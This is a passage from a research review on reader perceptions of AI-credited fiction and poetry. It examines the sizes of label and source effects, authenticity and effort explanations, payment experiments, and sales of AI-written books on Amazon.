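Appel, Malecki and colleagues ran the fairest source comparison of the period, using 200 texts so that the results depended less on which texts were chosen. They wrote 100 prompts, each asking for a story "as entertaining as possible" of no more than 400 words on a different subject, such as a creative saleswoman. German undergraduates each wrote one story in a supervised room, with 50 minutes and no internet. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, got the same prompts with no time limit. The researchers kept the story it wrote for each prompt rather than picking its best attempts.

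380 German speakers recruited through Prolific each read one randomly assigned story, and the study did not mention AI until the end. Student stories averaged 4.90 for transportation and AI stories 4.65, a gap of 0.21 standard deviations (*p* = 0.042), with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.41. Ratings of enjoyment, novelty and appreciation (for example, whether the story was thought-provoking) did not differ significantly. Readers' scores varied about as much for the AI stories as for the student stories, although Appel and colleagues had expected the student stories to vary more because undergraduates write so unevenly.

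Messingschlager and Appel had measured the label's effect on nearly the same scale and found a drop about twice as large. For readers at that time, then, being told that an AI wrote a story may have lowered scores more than an AI actually writing it. The comparison is loose because the studies used different stories and readers. The source effect is also more likely to be out of date, because it comes from comparing undergraduates with GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The label effect was measured on stories that people wrote, so better models can change it only by changing what readers expect of an AI. Even at the time, the source effect varied between studies. Appel and colleagues cite work by Raffloer and Green in which readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students.

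The student stories may have been more absorbing partly because they used more personal pronouns, which made up 11.4% of their words and 8.9% of the words in ChatGPT's stories. The difference was largest for "I", "me" and "my", at 2.8% against 0.2%, because the students often let a character tell the story and ChatGPT hardly ever did. Stories with more pronouns were more absorbing, and in the statistical model the difference in pronoun use accounted for 0.18 of the 0.25-point gap in absorption.

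However, nobody varied the pronouns independently, and the two sets of stories differed in other ways, including length. The students' stories averaged 406 words and ChatGPT's averaged 318. Longer stories were slightly more absorbing (a correlation of 0.11), but Appel and colleagues found that length did not significantly explain the gap between the students and ChatGPT. Almost every student story was longer than almost every AI story, which makes it very hard to separate length from authorship, and their estimate of length's contribution is so imprecise that length could account for the entire gap or none of it.

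Afterwards, readers rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a computer program had written their story. The average was 4.52 for AI stories and 4.23 for student stories, a difference that fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.067). Both averages were above the midpoint of 4, so readers were slightly inclined to suspect a program whichever kind of story they read. People who had used chatbots heavily over the past year rated AI stories about half a point higher than student stories, while people with little experience did not tell them apart. This finding is tentative because the difference between heavy and light users was also not quite significant.

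Readers who suspected that an AI had written the story were less transported by it (a correlation of −0.18) and enjoyed it a little less (−0.13), regardless of who had written it. They were also much less likely to think the author was a professional (−0.43). They rated the story before anyone mentioned AI, so the question about AI can't have lowered their ratings. But as with the pictures that Chen and colleagues studied, the correlations don't show whether the suspicion or the boredom came first.

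## 2023–2026: sixteen experiments on AI-credited creative writing

The largest set of label-swap experiments on fiction and poetry began with a study that found no penalty for stories. In early 2023, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, had ChatGPT write a factual piece and an invented one about each of three subjects: the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance and the Mona Lisa. In the invented moon landing, the astronauts walk into an alien tower. Each of 1,383 Americans read one piece of 500 to 600 words, credited either to ChatGPT or to "an author", and rated its quality, its creativity and their enjoyment of it from 1 to 7. Enjoyment averaged 4.86 under both credits. Quality and creativity averaged less than 0.1 lower under the AI credit, well within chance, and the invented pieces fared no differently from the factual ones.

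With about 690 readers per credit, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a drop as small as 0.15 standard deviations, so a small sample can't explain this result.

Their second experiment used poems about impermanence, regret and memory, also written by ChatGPT. Each poem had a first-person and a third-person version that were otherwise almost identical. This time the AI credit lowered all three ratings, by between 0.19 and 0.29 points. Most of the drop in enjoyment came from the first-person poems, whose rating fell from 4.99 when credited to "a poet" to 4.58 when credited to ChatGPT. The rating for the third-person poems fell only from 4.68 to 4.64. The researchers suggested that readers object when a machine seems to describe human experience as its own, and that the objection might fade as people got used to the tools.

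Raj and colleagues posted these results in March 2023 and withdrew them in June 2024, explaining that the findings did not accurately reflect what their new data suggested. By then they had run many more experiments, and the full series appeared in 2026.

### The series as a whole

Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) report sixteen preregistered experiments in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. They recruited all 27,491 participants in the United States through Prolific between March 2023 and June 2024. The poem experiment became Study 1a. The story experiment is apparently the pilot that they left out because some of its texts were non-fiction. They report in their *Online Appendix* that including the pilot gives similar overall results.

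The basic design hardly changed. Each person read one text, credited to an AI or to a human, and rated it. The AI was described as "the Artificial Intelligence (AI) tool ChatGPT" in the early studies and "an advanced AI model" in many later ones. In the studies after those with poems, the human was always described as "a participant in a prior study". Studies 1a to 1e used the same 1-to-7 ratings of quality, creativity and enjoyment as the preprint. From Study 2 onwards, the main measure was the text's appeal, which combined several questions from Berg's earlier work.

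| What the researchers varied | Studies | Participants analysed | Did the penalty change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First or third person | 1a, 1c | 1,342 and 2,753 | Larger for first-person poems on enjoyment; weaker sign of this in prose |
| Emotion; poem or prose | 1b | 2,755 | Not consistently |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | 1d, 1e | 2,739 and 3,510 | Smaller for aliens once, not again |
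| Artistic or objective judging | 2 | 3,590 | No |
| Articles praising AI's abilities | 3a | 1,526 | No |
| More information about the author | 3b | 1,799 | No, apart from the "tool" wording |
| A name, gender and picture for the AI | 3c, 3d, 3e, 4b | 864, 909, 908 and 1,280 | Larger once, then unchanged three times |
| A person using AI | 5a, 5b, 5c | 856, 665 and 1,572 | No |

Study 4a, with 423 participants, is missing from the table because it varied only the credit.

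Crediting the work to AI lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an announcement from Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works. That is a drop of about 0.3 points from a typical rating of 5. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary of the research for publishers, reports a standardised effect of 0.24 and a significant drop in 14 of the 16 studies.

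That is about half the drop Messingschlager and Appel found. They measured transportation, not quality or appeal, and they credited the human version to a named woman with a university education. Readers probably expect less of "a participant in a prior study." This could shrink the gap between the human and AI labels, because an anonymous amateur has little prestige, or widen it, because readers might mark an amateur generously and be more impressed by a competent story from one.

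Participants guessing the purpose of the study could also have produced some of the 0.24 penalty. Woodley and colleagues thought such demand effects mostly stay below 0.20 in online studies, so they are unlikely to explain all of it. No experiment in the series measured how much they contributed.

### Changing the story

Raj and colleagues first looked for stories that readers would not rate lower when credited to AI. They guessed that readers would mind AI authorship more when a text seemed more human.

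Study 1c retested the first-person result with short prose narratives from the newer GPT-4. The penalty to creativity and quality ratings was the same in both perspectives. For enjoyment, it was 0.43 points in the first person and 0.24 in the third, a difference that narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.060). Raj and colleagues treat the perspective effect as not holding up. That is fair for creativity and quality, but the enjoyment result looks more like a weaker version of the earlier one than a contradiction of it.

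The effect of character type was a clearer case of a result that did not replicate. In Study 1d, readers enjoyed stories about people less when AI got the credit (4.73 against 5.11), but enjoyed stories about aliens about equally under both credits (4.56 against 4.55). The researchers had predicted this difference, and it was significant. For Study 1e, they rewrote the stories to make the non-human characters seem less human, and added robots. This time, crediting AI lowered enjoyment of the alien stories from 3.31 to 3.10, and the creativity penalty was, if anything, larger for aliens than for people. Animals, which had made no difference before, now brought a significantly larger penalty for creativity and quality.

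Messingschlager and Appel had found a smaller penalty for AI-credited science fiction. In Study 1e, the AI credit likewise lowered enjoyment of robot stories less than enjoyment of stories about people, by 0.07 points compared with 0.33. But the difference was again not statistically significant (*p* = 0.078), and the credit still lowered the robot stories' creativity rating by 0.39. If readers do think a machine is better suited to writing about machines, the effect on their ratings is small and doesn't extend to every measure.

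Study 1b varied emotion and form, using a poem and a prose piece on each of a neutral, a happy and a sad subject. In the preregistered analysis, the AI credit had no significant baseline effect on creativity (*p* = 0.412) or quality (*p* = 0.909). Only enjoyment fell significantly (*p* = 0.029).

In that analysis, however, "baseline" refers only to emotionally neutral prose. The researchers used regression, which estimates how much each feature adds to or subtracts from a rating, and they included separate terms for how the credit's effect changed with emotion and with poetry. The term for the credit alone therefore estimates its effect when those other terms are zero, as they are for neutral prose. This was the only combination in which the AI credit did not noticeably lower creativity or quality ratings. Creativity averaged 4.76 with the human credit and 4.75 with the AI credit, and quality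 was slightly higher with the AI credit, though enjoyment fell from 4.76 to 4.51. In each of the other five combinations, all three ratings were lower with the AI credit. Averaged over all six, the AI credit lowered creativity by about 0.22 points, quality by 0.20 and enjoyment by 0.29.

Study 1a has the same problem, more severely. In the preregistered analysis of variance, which averages the credit's effect over all six poems, the credit significantly lowered every rating. A regression with a full set of extra terms shows no significant drop (*p* = 0.743 for creativity, 0.562 for quality and 0.896 for enjoyment), because its term for the credit measures the effect on only the third-person poem about impermanence, which roughly 220 people read. Without the extra terms, the effect reappears.

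Both studies are consistent with the average penalty, but the penalty varies within each. They used only six texts apiece, and the results for neutral prose in Study 1b, taken alone, would have suggested that the AI credit lowers enjoyment but not creativity or quality.

### Changing the reader's view of the AI

Earlier work had found that people resist algorithms more in matters of pleasure than in practical ones. Study 2 therefore left the stories unchanged but asked some readers to judge a story's artistry and others its objective quality and coherence. The AI credit lowered appeal from 5.68 to 5.28 for the first group and from 5.79 to 5.34 for the second, nearly the same amount. Asking readers to be objective didn't reduce the effect of the credit, though it may not have made a short story feel like a practical matter.

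Study 3a tested whether praising AI would reduce the penalty. Before the story, participants read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities, about its impressive reasoning or about quantum computing, or they read no article. The article on emotion had raised people's opinion of AI's emotional abilities in a pretest, but it did not reduce the penalty. In Study 3b, neither a factual description of the AI nor a humanising one made a significant difference.

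The other notable result that later studies did not reproduce came from Study 3c, where giving the AI a name, a gender, a picture and warmer language made the penalty significantly larger (*p* = 0.006). The researchers had predicted this because they thought people would resent a machine presented as a person. Study 3d repeated the test and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.529). Study 3e, which used even more human language, also found none (*p* = 0.922), as did Study 4b (*p* = 0.436).

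Study 3c was also unusual because crediting an AI with no name or picture did not significantly lower appeal (*p* = 0.264). The same comparison showed an effect in nearly every other study, so this result is a failure to replicate the main finding. But each of the four groups had only about 216 people, and a study that size would fail to detect a true effect of 0.24 about three times in ten, so one such failure among the later studies is not surprising.

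The same arithmetic limits what the failed interventions can show, because detecting a change in the penalty takes far more people than detecting the penalty itself. If the article on AI's emotional abilities had completely removed an average penalty, Study 3a, with about 190 people in each of its eight groups, would have detected the change only about 40% of the time. For artistic and objective judging, the same calculation gives about 95%, so the null result there is much stronger evidence. The evidence on names and pictures is also fairly good, because three studies in a row detected no difference.

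Berg accurately told Michigan Ross that "nothing reliably reduced the bias", but "nothing worked" slightly overstates the findings, because several of the studies could have missed an intervention that cut the bias by half.

In Studies 4a and 4b, the researchers tested whether readers had mixed feelings about AI-credited stories instead of just liking them less. Participants rated a text's good and bad qualities separately, from 1 to 4. A formula combined the two ratings into an ambivalence score, which was high when both ratings were high, and low when one was much higher than the other. The AI credit had no detectable effect on ambivalence, but it lowered appeal in both studies.

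The preprint also reported hints that people familiar with AI tools rated first-person poems credited to ChatGPT less harshly, and that women rated them more harshly. Across the whole series, neither familiarity nor any demographic trait changed the penalty consistently. The penalty also persisted through fifteen months of new models, which is some evidence that it doesn't wear off with exposure. Fifteen months is short, though, and Raj and colleagues leave open what happens later. Raj told PsyPost that everything about AI is "a moving target right now" (Dolan, 2026, *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*). Dolan adds that Prolific users tend to be fairly tech-savvy, so other readers could react differently.

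### Perceived authenticity

Raj and colleagues favour the explanation that readers like the same words less when AI is credited because the work seems less authentic, meaning less like a sincere expression of its maker. They asked about authenticity in eight of the sixteen studies, and they support this explanation with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect seems to pass through an intermediate judgment.

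Study 1c shows how this works, using the enjoyment ratings of third-person stories. The AI credit lowered enjoyment by 0.237 points in total. It also lowered perceived authenticity by 0.440 points. Among readers who had seen the same credit, each extra point of authenticity went with 0.549 more points of enjoyment. The part of the drop that seems to run through authenticity is therefore

−0.440 × 0.549 ≈ −0.242

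That leaves a direct effect of about +0.004, so the credit seems to make practically no difference once the analysis holds authenticity constant. In the combined analysis described in *The authenticity penalty*, the total effect was −0.327, of which −0.292 ran through authenticity and −0.034 did not.

Because the researchers assigned the credit at random, the experiments show that crediting AI caused readers to see the texts as less authentic. They do not establish that this perception lowered the ratings. The researchers did not assign authenticity; readers reported it themselves, in the same sitting as their ratings, so the two could be linked for other reasons. Someone who finds a story dull may call it inauthentic for that reason. A general distaste for AI may lower all of a reader's answers. Many people may also use "authentic" to mean nearly the same thing as "good".

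Splitting the effect also requires comparing different kinds of readers. Suppose two people give a story the same high authenticity score, one after seeing a human credit and the other after seeing an AI credit. The second person scored it high despite the credit, so they may have especially liked this story or may enjoy most stories. When readers with equal authenticity scores are compared, that extra enjoyment can hide the AI penalty, even if authenticity had no effect on ratings.

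There is reason for this caution, since controlling for many of the other measures in the series also removes the significant penalty. In Study 1c, this was true of how human the text seemed, how much emotion it stirred, how meaningful it was, and how much effort readers thought it took, which is the subject of the effort heuristic. With perceived effort held constant, the AI credit even appeared to raise enjoyment, by 0.303 points. In Study 2, controlling for how much readers liked the author also removed the significant penalty. These judgments are so closely correlated that it is hard to identify one as the cause statistically. In Study 1c, perceived authenticity correlated at about 0.6 with each of the three ratings, and at roughly the same level with meaningfulness and emotion.

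Raj and colleagues can partly answer this. Authenticity was still linked to the ratings after they controlled for all the other candidates, and it did well in study after study. At least one candidate failed the test, since how threatened readers said AI made them feel did not account for the penalty in Studies 3d and 3e. The researchers also say that authenticity appeals to them partly because it is the most elegant explanation, which is a reason to investigate it but not evidence that it is right.

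They slightly overstate one result when they write that controlling for authenticity made the penalty insignificant in every study that measured it. In Study 1d, this was true for quality and enjoyment, but the creativity penalty only shrank from 0.398 to 0.143 and was still significant.

An experiment that varied authenticity itself would be far more convincing. Researchers could credit the same story to a man writing about his own divorce or to a man filling an order for a content website, and do something similar with two AI credits. If authenticity causes the difference in ratings, readers should rate the story lower when it is credited to the hired writer, much as they do when it is credited to AI. None of the sixteen studies did this. Giving the AI a name and a face may have been a similar attempt, but a name doesn't give a machine experiences or feelings to write about sincerely.

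In *From AI labels to trust*, a study of AI-generated videos, viewers who saw an AI label judged the videos less authentic than viewers who saw no label, but the label did not directly change how much they trusted the videos or whether they meant to share them. Trust and sharing are different from enjoyment, so this doesn't refute the explanation for stories. The link between perceived authenticity and enjoyment still needs its own test.

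### When a person uses AI

Most writers who use AI probably don't hand over the whole job, so the results on partial help matter most in practice. In Study 3b, the penalty for AI credit was significantly smaller when the researchers described AI as a tool (*p* = 0.026). The gap narrowed because the human credit in that condition had also changed, to a participant who used AI as a tool, and this lowered the ratings on the human side. Study 5a used the same design and again found no significant difference between crediting a person using AI and crediting an AI used by a person.

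Study 5b compared three credits: an AI model, a participant, and a participant using an AI model. Both credits that mentioned AI lowered appeal. The drop was somewhat larger for the participant using AI, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.359).

The stories up to this point had all come from ChatGPT, which left open whether the AI credit hurts only mediocre work. For Study 5c, Raj and colleagues used five human stories that had won the Writer's Digest short story competition between 2018 and 2022. Appeal still fell by 0.393 points when they credited the stories to an AI, and by almost as much, 0.390 points, when they credited them to a person using one.

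The two penalties were nearly equal, but the difference between them is less certain than three decimal places suggest. With about 520 readers for each credit, and ratings that varied roughly as much as in Study 2, it is uncertain by about 0.16 points either way. A person's involvement might therefore have reduced the penalty by 0.1 points without the study detecting it, but is unlikely to have halved it.

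The credit in these studies was also vague. "A participant using an AI model" could mean someone who checked their spelling or someone who typed one sentence and copied out the reply, and readers had to guess which. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) were more specific in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* They had 407 people write essays or stories of 200 to 250 words, either alone, with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) only polishing their drafts, or with ChatGPT writing the first draft and the person steering the revisions. Then 786 other people each rated six of these texts from 1 to 5 stars, in half-star steps. About half of the raters were told truthfully how the texts had been written, whereas most of the credits in the Raj series were false.

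Disclosing that ChatGPT had written the first draft lowered ratings of both essays and stories (*p* < 0.001). Disclosing that it had only edited lowered ratings of stories (*p* = 0.011) but made no significant difference to essays. Among raters who were confident in their own writing, story ratings fell by 0.18 stars for editing and 0.26 for drafting, but the uncertainty around the two figures overlaps heavily, so the drop for editing may not really be smaller.

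This fits the Raj series better than it first seems to. Readers told only that a writer used AI may picture something like the drafting that Li and colleagues described. If so, there is no reason to expect the human's involvement to reduce the penalty much. A precise statement that AI corrected the grammar might lower ratings less than Studies 3b and 5a to 5c suggest, though there is no evidence that it would leave ratings of fiction unchanged.

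Telling raters that a person had written a text without AI did not significantly change its score. If that holds generally, readers in 2024 assumed human authorship unless told otherwise, and the AI penalty comes mainly from raters lowering scores for AI-credited texts, not raising them for human-credited ones.

Li and colleagues also gave each informed rater six texts made in the same way, so some raters read six AI-drafted stories in a row. The penalty remained, whereas Marco and colleagues had found no overall penalty when students believed that AI had written all sixty synopses they were given. But the raters in Li and colleagues' study knew that a crowd worker had submitted each text, and the researchers suggest that they gave less credit to someone who had let ChatGPT do the work. That is a judgment about the writer as much as the writing, and it would not arise for a story that nobody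 claimed to have written.

The penalty also varied with the rater. People who knew ChatGPT well rated stories 0.26 stars lower when told that AI had edited them, while the drop for disclosed AI drafting came mainly from people who knew it less well. Confident writers were generally harsher than unconfident ones. Splitting raters into groups after the fact easily produces patterns that don't last, as happened with the alien stories. A sturdier result is that scores for the same story varied significantly more among people who knew that AI had edited it (*p* = 0.005), so some raters evidently minded much more than others.

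## 2025–2026: reading time, payment and studies that found little effect

A reader who dislikes the idea of AI authors can rate a story low without giving anything up, whether or not it bored them. How much money or time they spend on it is a stricter test. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had people bid for the ending of a story they had half read and compared the bids with the ratings.

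### Bidding for the ending

In December 2024, researchers recruited 654 Americans through Prolific, a sample that matched the US population on age, race and gender. Everyone read a short biography of the author Jason Brown and a note saying that the unpublished story they were about to read was representative of his writing. GPT-4 had written the story after being told to imitate Brown and write about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. Half the participants were told nothing more and presumably thought Brown had written it. The other half read that ChatGPT had written it, above a picture of a robot typing on a laptop.

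The text broke off halfway, as the professor began to answer a student who had used AI for her assignment. Participants then stated the most they would pay out of a 50-cent bonus to read the rest, and the longest they would spend typing out a text to read it, up to six minutes.

The bids were binding. A random draw picked either money or work, and then an amount. Anyone who had bid at least that amount got the ending and gave the drawn amount, not their bid. Everyone else skipped the ending and gave nothing. Suppose the ending is worth 20 cents to a reader. If she bids 10 cents and the draw is 15, she misses an ending she would gladly have bought. If she bids 30 and the draw is 25, she pays more than the ending is worth to her. Only a bid of 20 avoids both mistakes, so she has no reason to misstate its value. Economists call this the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. The draw picked one minute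 of typing, and 542 people had offered at least that much.

After bidding, participants rated the story on seven statements from 0 to 10. The table gives four of those ratings and the three measures of money and time, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors.

| Measure | Human credit | Change under the AI credit |
|---|---|---|
| Money offered for the ending | 18.0 cents | −0.2 (± 2.5) |
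| Typing offered for the ending | 2.34 minutes | −0.04 (± 0.25) |
| Time spent on the first half | 162 seconds | −4 (± 13) |
| Narrator sounds authentic | 6.88 | −0.79 (± 0.35) |
| Deserves a top literary journal | 4.58 | −0.78 (± 0.38) |
| Creative and original idea | 6.21 | −0.46 (± 0.35) |
| Nuanced, complex characters | 4.85 | −0.24 (± 0.37) |

An index combining the seven ratings fell by 0.28 standard deviations (*p* < 0.001), about as much as in the sixteen experiments by Raj and colleagues, but the measures of money, work and reading time changed little.

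Afterwards, Abel and Johnson asked participants whether they would have bid differently had the other kind of author written the story. Most (61.9%) said no, 1.5% said they would have paid more for AI writing, and 36.6% said they would have paid more for a human's. Of this last group, 81.1% said human writing was more meaningful and 63.9% said they cared about writers' livelihoods. This group rated the story half a standard deviation lower when it was credited to AI and spent slightly less time reading it, but their bids hardly differed. Abel told his college's student newspaper, The Bowdoin Orient, that this surprised him (*Creative machine*, 2026). Johnson found it troubling, because what people pay for influences which writers get work.

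### How much the payment result rules out

Abel and Johnson conclude that the bias against AI may not carry over into payment, but their data also fit a small drop in bids. Across the whole sample, people who rated the story one standard deviation higher bid 4.8 cents more. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.28 standard deviations. If that difference had affected bids at the same rate, the AI group would have bid about 1.3 cents less (0.28 × 4.8). The observed drop was 0.2 cents, with a margin of 2.5 cents either way, so the data fit a drop of 1.3 cents about as well as no drop.

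Bids varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.5 cents around an average of 18 cents. Reliably detecting a drop of 1.3 cents would take about 2,400 readers per group, but the study had only about 327. The results rule out a collapse in demand, since they are hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 2.8 cents, or 15%. They don't, however, show that readers who rate AI stories lower pay just as much for them.

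The same goes for the 36.6%, because that group had only about 240 people and the comparison of their bids is uncertain by roughly four cents either way. The split is also partly circular, because participants said which author they would pay more for only after seeing a credit and rating the story. Someone who found the ChatGPT story dull had a reason to say that a human's would be worth more.

Readers also placed their bids after nearly three minutes of reading, when they may have wanted to know what the professor decided whether a person or an AI wrote the story. Abel and Johnson acknowledge that the result may not apply to the choice of whether to start a story labelled as AI. The most anyone could lose was 50 cents or six minutes, and bids were private, so nobody could use them to be seen supporting human writers. The bidding sliders also started at the same value for everyone, which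 may have pulled the two groups' bids closer together.

Reading time is meant to help here, because a bored reader can start skimming at the first line. But participants earned a flat $2.50, which gave them a reason to read at about the same speed whoever was credited as the author. The two groups may still have read differently, since 86% of the human-credit group remembered who had said a certain line, compared with about 80% of the AI group. They also had different expectations of the plot. About 35% of the human-credit group thought the professor would end up using AI for his own writing, compared with about 43% of readers who thought an AI was telling the story.

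Abel and Johnson also checked whether readers were dissatisfied with the ending. During the compulsory minute of typing, the AI group typed about three more words than the others' 19, which Abel and Johnson interpret as a sign that the AI group was not dissatisfied. This evidence is weak because the difference roughly halved and was no longer significant after they capped the most extreme word counts.

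A story about AI may also suit an AI author unusually well, and both groups had just read that it was representative of an established writer's work. Either could have kept demand up. The pattern also appears outside fiction. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a probability sample of UK adults. Labelling an article as AI-generated made it seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

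### Inferred effort

Todasco and Cesare found little effect even on ratings. In their experiment with two very short stories by Claude, the average of four ratings (creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend) was 4.72 out of 7 under the human name, 4.52 under Claude's and 4.37 with no author line. None of the differences was significant (overall test, *p* = 0.27). Todasco and Cesare had predicted that the stories with no author line would score between the other two groups, but those stories scored lowest.

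This looks like a contradiction of the larger studies, but it is not one. The gap between the human and AI credits was 0.20 on ratings with a standard deviation of about 1.42. The formula for sample size gives

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (0.20 ÷ 1.42)² ≈ 790

readers per group. After exclusions, the study had 77 readers for the human credit and 83 for the AI credit. The margin around the gap therefore runs from a penalty of 0.64 to an advantage for AI of 0.24. The 6.2% average penalty in the Raj series would be about 0.29 points here, close to the middle of that range. Todasco and Cesare themselves say that the true effect could be a small penalty, nothing or even a slight benefit.

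The label did clearly change how long readers thought the author had spent writing and refining the story. Their typical estimates were 148 minutes when the story was credited to a human, 75 minutes when it had no credit and 6 minutes when it was credited to Claude. These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few guesses of several days. (The ordinary average for the human credit was almost 19 hours, for a text of about 200 words.) The difference between the human credit and no credit was not quite significant, which suggests that most people who saw no author line imagined a human author.

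These estimates matter because of the effort heuristic, the habit of judging a work better because it seems to have taken more work. Under this explanation, an AI label first makes a story look effortless, and readers then value it less. Todasco and Cesare assigned the credits at random, which establishes the first step. Their evidence for the second step is a correlation. Within the AI group, people who guessed a longer writing time also enjoyed the story more (0.37), and the correlation was about as strong in the other two groups.

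But one of the two stories had no penalty for this to explain. In the statistical model, lower perceived effort reduced enjoyment of *The Endless Summer* by almost a full point. Yet enjoyment averaged 4.88 under Claude's name and 4.79 under the human one. The model therefore implies that the AI credit raised enjoyment by 1.1 points through some other route, which nobody has identified. It seems more likely that the effect runs partly the other way, and that readers who enjoy a story assume someone worked hard on it. Raj and colleagues also found that the AI credit appeared to improve enjoyment when they held perceived effort constant.

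The results for the other story, *Firefly Summer*, do fit the model, with enjoyment falling from 5.44 to 4.88 under the AI credit, about the drop predicted from lost effort. But only 34 readers saw that story under the human name, and the label's effect did not differ reliably between the two stories. Todasco and Cesare recommend varying perceived effort directly. Researchers could, for instance, credit the same story to a writer who spent an afternoon or a month on it, or to an AI that wrote one draft or fifty. This would show whether effort matters apart from who made the story.

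### Readers who like AI and readers who don't

An average effect near zero can hide differences between readers. Todasco and Cesare asked people to rate how positive they felt about AI, from 1 to 5. Each standard deviation increase in that rating went with 1.17 more points of willingness to recommend the AI-credited story, but only 0.39 more for the human-credited one (*p* = 0.006 for the interaction). On those slopes, the AI credit lowers willingness to recommend by roughly 1.1 points among readers one standard deviation less positive about AI than average. Among readers one standard deviation more positive than average, it has no negative effect and may have a positive one.

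That is a much stronger pattern than Messingschlager and Appel found, since warmth towards AI made no reliable difference to the penalty in their second experiment. Some of the difference may come from what was measured. They measured absorption, which readers can hardly choose, while recommending a story is a small public endorsement of whatever produced it, so a reader gripped by an AI's story might still not want to send it to a friend.

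Sample size is another possible reason, since a significant interaction in such a small study is likely to be exaggerated. Raj and colleagues had far more participants and found no consistent role for familiarity with AI tools. But people can be familiar with these tools without approving of them. Someone can use a chatbot at work every day and still resent its use in writing a short story.

Abel and Johnson's results are consistent with Todasco and Cesare's, subject to the caveat about circularity. The rating penalty was large among people who said they would pay more for human writing and close to zero among the rest. If that holds up, an average penalty of a quarter of a standard deviation would describe few readers. A magazine that printed an AI label would mostly put off one part of its audience and leave the rest indifferent.

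### Learning the author after reading

An AI credit printed above a story can lower readers' expectations or attention as they read, and it can also change how they rate the story afterwards. A credit revealed at the end can affect only the rating.

In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 Japanese readers each read four texts and rate their supposed authors on 27 statements about qualities such as trustworthiness, competence and likability. After these ratings, the researchers told readers that a certain share of the text, from 0% to 100%, was AI-generated or AI-edited, and highlighted the sentences concerned. Readers then rated the author again on the same statements. GPT-4o had produced all the texts, so the stated share was arbitrary.

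Readers' opinions of the author generally fell after they learned that AI was involved, and fell further the larger AI's stated share of the writing. The drop was largest for personal writing, such as a letter of thanks. Imaginative writing (two passages of fiction and a prose poem) did somewhat better. The author's perceived competence fell less for these pieces than for factual texts such as an encyclopedia entry, though perceived trustworthiness and likability did not differ reliably. Readers who knew more about AI lowered their opinions less.

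One reader, told that an imaginative text was 30% AI, commented that it was skilful but "doesn't feel heartfelt". Imaginative writing drew more complaints about a lack of human effort than any other kind, 24 out of 103, which is some support for the effort explanation. Some readers thought better of the author after being told that AI had written none of the text.

So a label can lower opinions of an author even when it comes too late to affect the reading. The study can't show whether an earlier label would have had a different effect, because no group saw the credit before reading. The ratings also concern the author's character, not the story, and a person may think less of a writer who used AI without enjoying the passage any less in retrospect. Readers could easily have guessed the study's purpose, since they answered the same 27 statements before and after an announcement about AI.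 From the second text onwards, they also knew that a reveal was coming.

Chen and colleagues cite an experiment that gives closer evidence about works themselves. People rated an image without knowing who had made it, then rated it lower after learning that AI had. To find out whether showing the credit before a story lowers ratings more than showing it afterward, researchers would need to randomly assign readers of the same story to see the credit first, last or never.

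Outside the laboratory, late reveals also tend to involve a broken promise. Fansplaining's *Heated Rivalry is at the Center of Fanfic's AI Reckoning* describes the reaction to a 25-page document that anonymous fans of a television series published in June 2026. They had searched the web code of stories on the Archive of Our Own, a large free fan fiction site, for traces left by pasting text straight from Claude, and they listed 38 works. At least one popular writer on the list had publicly denied using AI. Some readers who had defended accused writers felt betrayed, while others just wanted the next chapter. One commented that "if u enjoyed the story that is all that matters". Readers' anger at being lied to is difficult to separate from dislike of AI prose, which many of them had evidently enjoyed.

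The archive also lets writers tag a story as created with generative AI, and about 10,000 of its more than 17 million works have this tag. A fan named Jen told Fansplaining that she ignored tagged stories but appreciated the honesty. Abel and Johnson's experiment didn't test whether people would avoid a story entirely, as she does, because its participants all read the first half. The tag doesn't drive everyone away, though, since the most liked story that has it has more than 200,000 hits. In a survey of more than 5,000 people by Ellipsus, a writing platform that markets itself as opposed to AI, 97.8% said they actively avoid writing that they suspect of being AI-generated. People who answer such a survey are hardly typical, and saying this, like giving a low rating, requires them to give up very little.

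### Books sold without a label

Book sales involve far more money than a 50-cent bonus, but they can't yet show whether an AI label makes people pay less, because buyers rarely see one. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) notes that Amazon requires authors who publish through it to report AI-generated text but doesn't tell customers. Sales can show how AI-written books do when buyers aren't told about the AI.

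Reimers and Waldfogel ran detection software on more than 50,000 randomly chosen Amazon ebooks and used the number of customer ratings as a stand-in for sales. On average, books with detected AI text drew about 61% fewer ratings than comparable books without it, and their star ratings were about 0.2 lower. Most of the gap arises because newcomers and previously less successful authors adopted AI most. Comparing books by the same author leaves just over a third of it. In 2023, AI books in eight subcategories drew about 89% fewer ratings than other books, but only about 35% fewer than non-AI books by the same writer. The gap has narrowed each year since.

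Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, used sales records for 14,419 self-published novels and other works of genre fiction on Amazon. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text. Books in which a detector attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI made up 20% of titles and 12.1% of sales, while books with no detected AI text made up 62.9% of titles and 71.7% of sales. The average AI-heavy book therefore sold roughly half as many copies as the average book with no detected AI text. The AI-heavy books' share of sales still rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026, and the most successful one sold 80,431 copies.

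These are differences between works, so they don't measure the effect of a label, and they depend on the detector being right. But they show that many people will pay for fiction containing a good deal of AI text when nothing on the page mentions AI. This is consistent with Abel and Johnson's finding but doesn't confirm it, because their readers knew that AI was involved.

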